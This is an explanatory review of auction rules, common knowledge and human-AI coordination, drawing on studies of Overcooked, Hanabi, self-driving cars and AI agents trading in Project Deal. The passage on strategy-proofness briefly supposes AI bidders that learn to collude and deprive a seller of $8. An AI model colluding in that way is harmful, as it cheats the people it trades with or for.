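Strategy-proof rules do not exist for every problem. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules let one person dictate the result. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the way around this result that is most relevant to AI agents is to restrict the preferences that participants can have. Auction designers, for example, assume that every bidder would rather pay less. For voting, Börgers and Li suggest letting one person choose two options and the others decide between them by majority. The voters then have a dominant strategy, but the person who chooses the options still has to predict how they will vote.

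Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules for trade between one buyer and one seller can guarantee every worthwhile sale while keeping trade voluntary and needing no outside money. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats this as a reason to ask which goal to relax, and what would be lost by relaxing it. The price cap, for instance, relaxes the guarantee of every worthwhile sale. An owner who values the painting at only 30 but asks for 55 misses a sale to a buyer who values it at 50.

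Strategy-proofness also doesn't prevent collusion, because it only rules out gains that one player can make by acting alone. If the lamp is worth $10 to Ann and $8 to Ben, and nobody else is bidding, Ben can agree to bid nothing if Ann pays him $4. She then gets the lamp free and, after paying him, gains $6 instead of $2, while he gets $4 instead of nothing. The seller loses the $8 Ann would otherwise have paid, so these rules would not protect a person who sells to AI bidders that have learned to collude.

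### When the operator breaks the rules

When Ann bids honestly, the auctioneer learns the most she is willing to pay. If she bids $100 and the next-highest bid is $60, the auctioneer can claim that bid was $99, and she can't check. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid, even when the second-highest was much lower. They also cite a trade newsletter's report that online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids came in.

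Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules when bidders can't see one another's bids. They prove that no auction can have all three properties in this table if it maximises expected revenue and charges only the winner.

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winner pays second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
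| Rising clock | No | Yes | Yes |

The clock auction protects Ann because the auctioneer never learns how high she would have gone. An auctioneer who invents a rival bid to push up the price therefore risks making her quit and losing the sale.

That deterrent depends on the auctioneer being unable to predict Ann's limit. In Akbarpour and Li's model, the auctioneer knows only how bidders' values are distributed. An auctioneer who had learned from Ann's past purchases that she would almost certainly stay until $100 could invent bids up to $95 with little risk. A seller's private knowledge of her own costs can also undermine credibility. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that when only the seller knows her costs, even the best auction in which winners pay their own bids is no longer credible, although a rising-price auction still can be.

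### Markets with AI agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, negotiating freely without such rules. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Fixed prices would have removed Opus's advantage in haggling, but also prevented some of the deals.

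Simple rules can help weaker AI agents as well as people. Zhu and colleagues tested four older language models, chosen because they still made mistakes. In second-price auctions, the models bid $2.67 too little on average, whereas people tend to bid too much. An ascending clock auction cut this to about $0.50, even though the models couldn't see when rivals quit. Explaining that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, also made the sealed bids more accurate. The rules make it unnecessary to predict what opponents will do, and asking the models to think about their opponents made their bids less accurate, by $0.76 on average.

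Research on markets that mix people and AI agents is at an early stage. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) argues that designers should study the rules together with the population that will use them, because the same simulated agents gained under some rules and lost under others. Better reasoning can shrink a market, because buyers stop buying if they correctly infer that most of the goods on offer are ones the sellers know to be bad. The paper also considers the objection that rules that learn from data may be hard for people to understand and open to manipulation.

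Even a strategy-proof rule can't help someone whose agent misunderstands what they want. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

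## Does coordination require common knowledge?

Strategy-proof rules make it unnecessary to predict other people, but friends who want to meet have to predict each other, because each has to go where the other will go. To be certain of meeting, they need common knowledge of the plan, which unreliable messages can't give them. If a good chance of meeting is enough, they need much less, and sometimes only one of them has to know the other's habits.

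### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Two generals, Ann and Ben, face an enemy from opposite sides. If both attack at dawn, they win, but a general who attacks alone loses badly. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

Ann sends a message proposing an attack. She can't safely attack yet, because Ben may not have received it. When Ben gets the message he sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it will reach Ann, and if it doesn't, she will stay in camp. Ann could acknowledge his confirmation, but she wouldn't know whether her acknowledgement had arrived.

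Suppose an attack is safe after five messages are delivered but not after four. Whoever sent the fifth can't tell whether it arrived. If it didn't, only four got through and attacking isn't safe. So five messages are not enough, and the same argument rules out any other number.

In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) proved that if a plan for two generals never lets one attack alone, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that they also proved such a plan never leads to an attack when messages can fail to arrive.

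Real generals might accept a small risk of attacking alone rather than insist on a plan that rules it out. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that they may still fail to coordinate.

### The email game

In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) uses a simple version of Rubinstein's game. The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only one of the two generals, Ann, finds out which. A general who attacks a strong enemy loses 2 points. Against a weak enemy, each general gains 1 point if both attack, but a general who attacks alone loses 2. A general who stays in camp gets 0. Attacking a weak enemy is therefore better than staying in camp only if the chance that the other general attacks is above two-thirds.

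If the enemy is weak, Ann's computer emails Ben's. His computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost. Each general then sees only how many emails their own computer sent. Suppose one email in ten gets lost.

| What the general sees | What may have happened | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's computer sent none | The enemy is strong | Stay |
| Ben's computer sent none | The enemy is strong (91%), or Ann's email got lost (9%) | Stay |
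| Ann's computer sent one | Her email got lost (53%), or Ben's confirmation did (47%) | Stay |
| Ben's computer sent one | His confirmation got lost (53%), or Ann's reply to it did (47%) | Stay |

In the third row, Ann knows that the enemy is weak. But if her email got lost, Ben is in the second row and will stay in camp. The chance that he attacks is therefore at most 47 per cent, which is too low for her to attack. In the fourth row, Ben knows that the enemy is weak and that Ann knows it. But if his confirmation got lost, Ann is in the third row and will stay, so he stays too.

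However many emails get through, a general's last email is more likely to have been lost than the reply to it, because the reply can be lost only if that email arrived. The same step therefore repeats at every round, and neither general attacks even after 50 confirmations.

### Near-common belief

Ann and Ben would do better without the confirmations. Suppose Ann's computer sends one email and Ben's can't reply. If Ben receives it, he knows that Ann knows the enemy is weak, and he attacks. Ann can't be sure that he received it, but there is a 90 per cent chance that he did, so attacking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 to her. When the enemy is weak, they attack together nine times out of ten.

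This plan works even though Ann doesn't know that Ben knows the enemy is weak. But with automatic confirmations, not hearing back gives her a reason to think her email got lost, which starts the chain of doubt.

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) gives a way to measure this difference. A fact is common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. After Ben receives the single email, the enemy's weakness is common 90 per cent belief. In the game with confirmations, the level of common belief never rises above 47 per cent, however many emails arrive, but an attack needs more than 67 per cent.

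*Beyond unison*, a paper on group music-making, summarises the general result that common p-belief supports roughly the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge when p is close to 1. So a small doubt at every layer can harm coordination less than having complete certainty for only 50 layers.

### Equilibrium without common knowledge

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players' choices are a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do. No player needs to know anything about what the others know, although many economists used to think that players in a Nash equilibrium must have common knowledge of each other's strategies.

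Players are often unsure what the others will do, so Aumann and Brandenburger also consider players who only assign probabilities to each other's actions. With two players, these expectations form an equilibrium if the players' payoffs, their rationality and their expectations of each other are mutual knowledge. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben may choose either of two actions. She knows that he is rational, and she knows his payoffs and what he expects from her, so both actions must be best responses to his expectations. The same is true of the actions that Ben thinks Ann may choose.

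With three or more players, Ann and Ben might have different expectations about Cara. The conditions are then stricter. Any differences between the players' expectations must come only from differences in their information, and the expectations themselves must be common knowledge. (Players can also reach an equilibrium by accident, without meeting any of these conditions.)

This is consistent with Rubinstein's result. Aumann and Brandenburger start with players who already know what to expect from each other, while the generals have difficulty forming those expectations. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions also don't ensure a good equilibrium. Two generals who both stay in camp are in equilibrium, for instance. In one of the paper's examples, Rowena and Colin get 2 points each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Each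 knows that the other will choose the second, so both choose it and get 1 point instead of 2.

### When players stop reasoning

In the email game, players who follow the chain of doubt all the way fail to coordinate, but Strzalecki shows that players who stop after a few steps can succeed. He assumes that level-0 generals attack regardless of what they see. A level-1 Ann expects Ben to attack, so she attacks as soon as she knows the enemy is weak, and a level-1 Ben attacks as soon as an email arrives. A level-2 Ann realises that a level-1 Ben who has heard nothing will stay in camp, so she waits for a confirmation.

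The table shows how many emails a general's own computer must have sent before that general attacks, in the level-k model.

| Level | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

These numbers keep rising with the level, so very deep reasoners would hardly ever attack. In a cognitive hierarchy, the numbers can stop rising because even deep reasoners think that many of the others are shallow. If players reason 1.5 steps on average and one email in ten gets lost, Ben attacks once he has received an email, provided his level is above 0, and Ann attacks at any level once she has received a confirmation. Strzalecki proves that under fairly general assumptions about players' beliefs, some finite number of messages is enough for players of every level to attack. Some players can even reason without limit, as long as they are less than a third of the population.

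The result depends on what non-reasoners do. If they never attack, nobody else has a reason to, and all levels stay in camp.

Coordination may also depend on inexperience. Strzalecki cites an experiment by Camerer in which people played a version of the email game several times, with a cap on the number of messages. In the early rounds, everyone who saw six or more messages attacked. As people gained experience, they waited for more messages, until they wanted more than the cap allowed and coordination became impossible. They may have started to think further ahead, or come to expect others to do so.

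*Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (Kneeland, 2016) found that limited depth also explains how people behave in related coordinated attack games, including a difference between their responses to public and private information that equilibrium theory predicts incorrectly.

### How people respond to shared knowledge

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested how much people need to know before they risk relying on a partner. In four experiments with 1,033 people, they paired participants as butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit, but only if the butcher made hot dogs. Making hot dogs was worthwhile for the butcher only when their price was high enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*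 gives these approximate results.

| What the baker knows about the butcher | Bakers who made hot dog buns |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since the messenger told only her the price | 10% |
| He knows the price, but not that she does | Just under half |
| He also knows that she knows, but not that she knows he does | Just under half |
| Both heard the price over a loudspeaker | 90% |

Thomas gave slightly different overall figures of 15, 50 and 85 per cent in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). With either set of figures, a public announcement raised the share far more than one more layer of private messages did.

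De Freitas and colleagues point out that a public signal might prompt people to coordinate without any thought about who knows what, but their experiments make this less likely. They showed people videos of two guards seeing a coffee spill, and asked whether it was reasonable to credit the guards with beliefs about each other's beliefs 18 layers deep. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent agreed, compared with 17.5 per cent when each had been hidden from the other. So people do connect public events with deep mutual understanding, though the participants were judging other people and not making risky choices of their own.

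People sometimes coordinate better without common knowledge. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You Better Play 7*, gave players advice in a weak-link game, where the lowest number anyone picks limits everyone's payoff. Under some conditions, players coordinated more often when they merely knew that the others knew the advice than when the advice was common knowledge.

People can also mistake shared knowledge for common knowledge. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports an experiment in which 680 people were paired to play colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only her own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and her office. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to her office. Each player started with $10. For players who said they were sure their colleague would make the same choice, meeting in the canteen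 cost 1 cent, going to their separate offices cost 2 cents, and choosing differently cost $9.21.

Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to her office, because her colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should do the same, because her colleague may arrive at 8:50 and reason this way. The same argument applies to every earlier arrival time, so a pair is safe only if both always go to their offices. Each of them would then keep $9.80 over ten rounds.

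Players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. Most people went to the canteen if they arrived before 8:50, and those who arrived by 8:30 were very confident that their colleague would go there too. They were usually right, so it is hard to blame the low earnings on any one player. Someone who went to her office at 8:20 while everyone else went to the canteen would have lost her money even faster.

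The bakers in Thomas and colleagues' experiment were more careful with shared knowledge than the players in the canteen game, probably because the experimenters told them explicitly what each side knew. The canteen players had to work this out for themselves, as people usually do outside the laboratory.

### When only one player can predict the other

Suppose Ann has lunch at the same café every day, and Ben, who knows this, goes there to join her. If both enjoy the company, neither would gain by eating elsewhere. They have reached an equilibrium through a single best response by Ben, and Ann didn't need to know anything about him.

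People sometimes make themselves predictable on purpose. *Communication and action predictability* describes Thomas Schelling's advice that people who have agreed to meet in a city but haven't said where should go somewhere obvious, such as Karl's Church in Vienna.

Ben's prediction has to be accurate enough for the stakes. If he loses little by eating alone, he can act on a rough guess about Ann, but a general with the payoffs above must be more than two-thirds sure that the other general will attack. Ann's and Ben's interests also have to be close enough that Ann is content with her choice once Ben has responded to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Ann predictably cooperates, Ben's best response is to defect, and she will wish she had defected too.

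Ann also must not second-guess Ben. When they meet on a narrow pavement, Ben can step around Ann if she keeps walking straight. If she tries to step around him too, they may end up face to face again.

Even when all of this holds, Ann and Ben may coordinate on a worse outcome. Suppose both generals know that the enemy is weak, and Ben can predict perfectly whether Ann will attack. If she attacked, he would too, without any emails between them. But if Ann doesn't know about his ability, she may not dare to attack, and Ben will predict this and stay in camp. Both of them would gain if she learned how well he can predict her, whereas in Chicken a predictor does better by hiding its ability.

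When the players prefer different outcomes, one-sided knowledge doesn't determine who gets their way. The standard example is the battle of the sexes. In the version in *Moral Judgments of In-Group and Out-Group Harm*, Marcia and Chris want to spend the evening together, but she prefers bowling and he prefers the cinema. Some plausible payoffs are below, with Marcia's first.

| | Chris goes bowling | Chris goes to the cinema |
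|---|---|---|
| Marcia goes bowling | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Marcia goes to the cinema | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If neither can predict the other, they may end up in the equilibrium where both randomise. Each then goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time, so they meet on four evenings in nine and each gets an average payoff of 2/3. If Chris always goes to the cinema and Marcia knows it, she goes too, and she gets 1 while he gets 2. Both gain from her being able to predict him, but he gains more. If he always went to her favourite instead, she would get 2 and he would get 1.

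A person with settled habits could be in Chris's position with an AI system that adapts to them, as long as the system predicts real people as well as it predicts the artificial partners it trained with.

Marcia can still get her way if she commits herself first and Chris sees it, for example by sending him a photo of two bowling tickets before he leaves work. That makes her the Stackelberg leader. This works only if Chris responds to what she does. If he goes to the cinema out of habit whatever she sends him, they will end up in different places.

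## Can an AI coordinate with people by adapting on its own?

An AI system can often work well with a stranger on a simple shared task without agreeing on anything beforehand. It needs practice with partners who behave differently from itself, but it doesn't need a detailed model of people. Coordination is more likely to fail when the person is also adapting or can't tell what the AI is doing.

### Why practice with copies fails

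Most of the evidence comes from a research version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook in a small shared kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both players earn the same points for every delivery, so their interests never conflict. They only have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

AI systems have reached superhuman strength at games like Go through self-play, practising against copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) why self-play works less well for cooperation. A Go program prepares for a perfect opponent, so a person's mistakes only help it. In one of their examples, a program in a competitive game expects 3 points and gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the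 program expects 8 points because it counts on the person to do her part, but they get only 1 when she makes a mistake.

Agents trained with copies of themselves also develop habits that a person has no reason to share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, cooks can walk clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as both go the same way. The self-play agents usually expected one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots, and waited for soup from it while the person was filling the other.

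Carroll and colleagues responded by training a program to imitate human players, using about eight recorded games in each kitchen, and then training an AI cook with this program as its partner. Sixty people each played with one kind of AI cook. In three of the five kitchens, the cook trained with the imitation program scored higher than two kinds trained only with AI agents. In the other two kitchens, it scored about as high as the better of them.

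The human model helped less with real people than in simulations. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents. In a cramped kitchen, for example, these agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when someone was in the way, and people learned to stay clear of that route.

### Practising with varied partners

The human model may have helped simply because it played erratically and so exposed the AI cook to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results without modelling people. In their method, called Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that the agents would develop different habits, and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent to cook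 with all 96 copies.

In an online experiment with 114 people, participants delivered significantly more soups with the new agent than with a self-play agent or an agent trained on a human model, and they preferred the new agent as a partner. When paired with a simulated person, the agent's team delivered 10.6 soups a game, but only 4.7 if the agent had practised solely with fully trained partners and not with unskilled copies. The human model was built from half of just five games per kitchen, so better data about people might still have helped.

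Training an agent only to raise the shared score gives it no incentive to accommodate what a person wants to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a Fictitious Co-Play agent that spoils a person's plan to cook tomato soup. The paper also found that programs that imitate people reproduce only part of the range of human play, so they are unreliable substitutes for people in tests.

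### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

An agent can also learn to avoid habits that a stranger couldn't guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies of an agent can settle on one of the nine and always score 1 point. If separately trained agents that do this are paired, they choose the same lever only a ninth of the time and average 0.11 points. They would do better to pull the tenth lever and score 0.9 every time.

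During practice, other-play shuffles the labels of interchangeable options differently for each copy of an agent. The copies can no longer agree on "the third lever", but both can recognise the one that pays less, so they learn to choose it.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players can give each other a limited number of hints, and the highest possible score is 25. One kind of self-play agent averaged 24.0 points with itself but 2.5 with separately trained agents of the same kind. Other-play raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.3. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

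Hu and colleagues also trained agents as level-k players, but separately trained agents at level 5 scored only about 2 points together. The lever example illustrates why. If a level-0 player chooses at random, each of the nine better levers is worth 0.1 on average and the odd one 0.09, so a level-1 player picks one of the nine arbitrarily. Every higher level copies that choice, and a separately trained series of agents will probably copy a different one. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) later got much better results by training all the levels at once.

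Other-play is limited because the designer must know which options are interchangeable. This is easy with card colours but much harder with driving habits.

### Recent results with human partners

In a cooking task in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people scored higher on average with one AI agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25. That agent had practised with a deliberately varied set of conventions, and no other agent tested exceeded the expert's average.

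In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared that method with five others, including Fictitious Co-Play and a new one that varies both the partners and the kitchens. Their 73 participants scored significantly higher with the new agent than with any other, although it had not trained in the two test kitchens and four of the other five had. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

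During training, the new agent learned to predict how the kitchen would look a moment later, which partly depends on what the partner does. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and it adjusted to the skill of artificial partners. It put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add another if the partner was skilled, but walked to a pot that needed only one more onion if the partner was unskilled.

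Language models have a different problem in this game, because they can take too long to decide. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), players made burgers in real time and lost points for late orders. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored −43 with simple artificial partners when it used a standard agent design called ReAct. In the researchers' own design, a simple program keeps cooking while the language model revises the program's rules. The model can also write down what it infers about its partner's habits.

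They tested these designs with 68 people, using GPT-4o-mini in every case.

| AI partner | Average score, first kitchen | Average score, second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99 | 115 |
| Reflexion, which also reviews its past play | 98 | 120 |
| New design without notes on the person | 103 | 152 |
| New design with notes on the person | 112 | 161 |

The notes added 8 or 9 points, not much more than the standard errors of these averages, so chance could explain the gain. In the second kitchen, people preferred the version without notes.

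A language model can also do all its reasoning before the game. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model wrote a fixed program that predicts the partner's behaviour and then chooses an action. This cut decision time by 97 per cent compared with consulting a language model during play. With people, the program had a higher average score in all five kitchens than versions that made no predictions or ignored the ones they made, though not every difference was significant. With AI partners, the version that ignored its predictions did better in six of ten comparisons, perhaps because those partners were harder to predict.

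A team can score well without coordinating well. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the AI cook could do most of the work alone, so team scores were a poor measure of how much people were learning. People did adapt, delivering a growing share of the dishes. Because scores can hide poor coordination, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also counted collisions per delivery. It found that AI agents generally scored lower with its 40 human participants than with each other, which it attributes to differences in people's experience of the game.

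Tasks that rely on language can show a similar gap. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), an AI system arranged a layout from a partner's instructions, and the layout was less accurate when the partner was a person. People gave instructions a little at a time, while most language models described the whole layout at once. The layouts made from people's instructions were worse mainly in the proportions of individual elements, which are hard to put into words.

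### Driving among people who react

A self-driving car has to coordinate with people who have never practised with it. If it assumes that other drivers will keep going whatever it does, it may wait a long time to merge into heavy traffic. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had the car predict how a driver would react to each manoeuvre it was considering. They used examples of human driving to estimate what drivers care about, assumed that a driver would choose the best response to the car's actions, and let the car choose the manoeuvre with the best predicted outcome.

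This makes the car much like a Stackelberg leader, except that a real driver has to guess its plan from its first movements. In a driving simulator, the car learned to slow people down by moving in front of them. At a crossing, it edged backwards to encourage the other driver to go first.

Whether a car uses its prediction of another driver to push in or give way depends on its objective. Suppose merging now would save the car 5 seconds but delay the driver behind it by 8. The car will merge if its objective counts only its own time, but wait if it counts both equally. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) adds the other driver's inconvenience to the car's objective, and the car then leaves more space when it merges in front of someone. Pushing in also requires a very reliable prediction because, as in the game of Chicken, a crash is far worse than giving way.

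Other planners assign levels of reasoning to drivers. Suppose a level-0 driver ignores everyone else at a junction. A level-1 driver then gives way, and a level-2 driver goes first because she expects others to give way. Two level-1 drivers may wait for each other indefinitely, while two level-2 drivers may crash. In *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2018) had a simulated car estimate each driver's level from her movements and adjust its own driving. The estimate may soon be wrong, since a person's level varies so much from game to game.

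### How one-sided adaptation fails

Two partners who both adapt can keep getting in each other's way. Suppose a person and an AI cook meet head-on in the ring-shaped kitchen. They can move again only if exactly one of them turns round. The table shows how likely this is after each collision.

| | Person never turns | Person turns half the time | Person always turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI never turns | 0 | 50% | 100% |
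| AI always turns | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| AI tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An AI cook that always gives way is ideal for a stubborn person but no help to someone who gives way just as readily. To do better than chance, it has to account for how readily the person changes direction as well as which way they usually walk.

Language models may be especially prone to overreacting. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of people with groups of language models in a game where all members shared a goal. People's choices stabilized as they played, while the models often changed theirs too much for the group to converge.

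A person may also misread the machine. In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi tests, one self-play agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". A person would have no better way of knowing what the hint meant. Likewise, a driver might think that a self-driving car edging backwards at a crossing is faulty or trying to park.

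An AI system can also mistake a person's response to its behaviour for a preference. Suppose Ann uses the left pot only because the AI cook keeps blocking the right one. If the AI concludes that she prefers the left pot and keeps using the right one, its predictions about her will keep coming true, and neither of them will discover that sharing both pots works better.

A person may change after the AI system has learned to predict her. Albrecht and Stone note that early modelling methods assumed that the other agent's behaviour was fixed, and they list changing behaviour among the field's open problems. Carroll and colleagues' human model never learned, so an AI cook trained with it could not discover how to benefit from a partner who learns.

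### When people can predict the machine too

A robot can find out how adaptable a person is by briefly insisting on its own plan. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) had people carry a table through a doorway with a robot. They could turn the table either way, but one way was better because it gave the robot a clearer view of the door. If the person preferred the other way, the robot kept trying the better way for a while, then followed the person's preference if she didn't switch. More people ended up using the better way with this robot than with one that had only learned their preference, and people trusted the two robots about equally.

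People can also learn to predict a robot by doing its job. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013), people and robots swapped roles while practising a task. These teams worked together more smoothly than teams in which the person taught the robot by rewarding good moves, and people trusted the robot more. Swapping roles also showed the robot how the person wanted its job done, so the person's better understanding may explain only part of the improvement.

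*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) is a cleaner test because it changes only what the person knows. The AI cook in Overcooked stays the same, but a separate program predicts its next few moves and shows them as arrows on the person's screen. Teams performed better with these predictions.

Simple messages can make a machine easier to predict when its interests partly conflict with a person's. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with Machines*, tested a learning algorithm in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The algorithm chose among several strategies and switched when its earnings fell below a target that it adjusted as it played. With some strategies, it proposed a way to cooperate and punished anyone who departed from it. It didn't learn from records of human play. Without messages, people often failed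 to cooperate, whether they were playing with the algorithm or with each other.

When players could send short messages, such as proposals, threats and complaints about broken promises, cooperation roughly doubled. People then cooperated with the algorithm about as often as with one another. Conversation similarly helped people cooperate with GPT-5.2. Two copies of the algorithm cooperated even more reliably, largely because they kept their promises and people often didn't.
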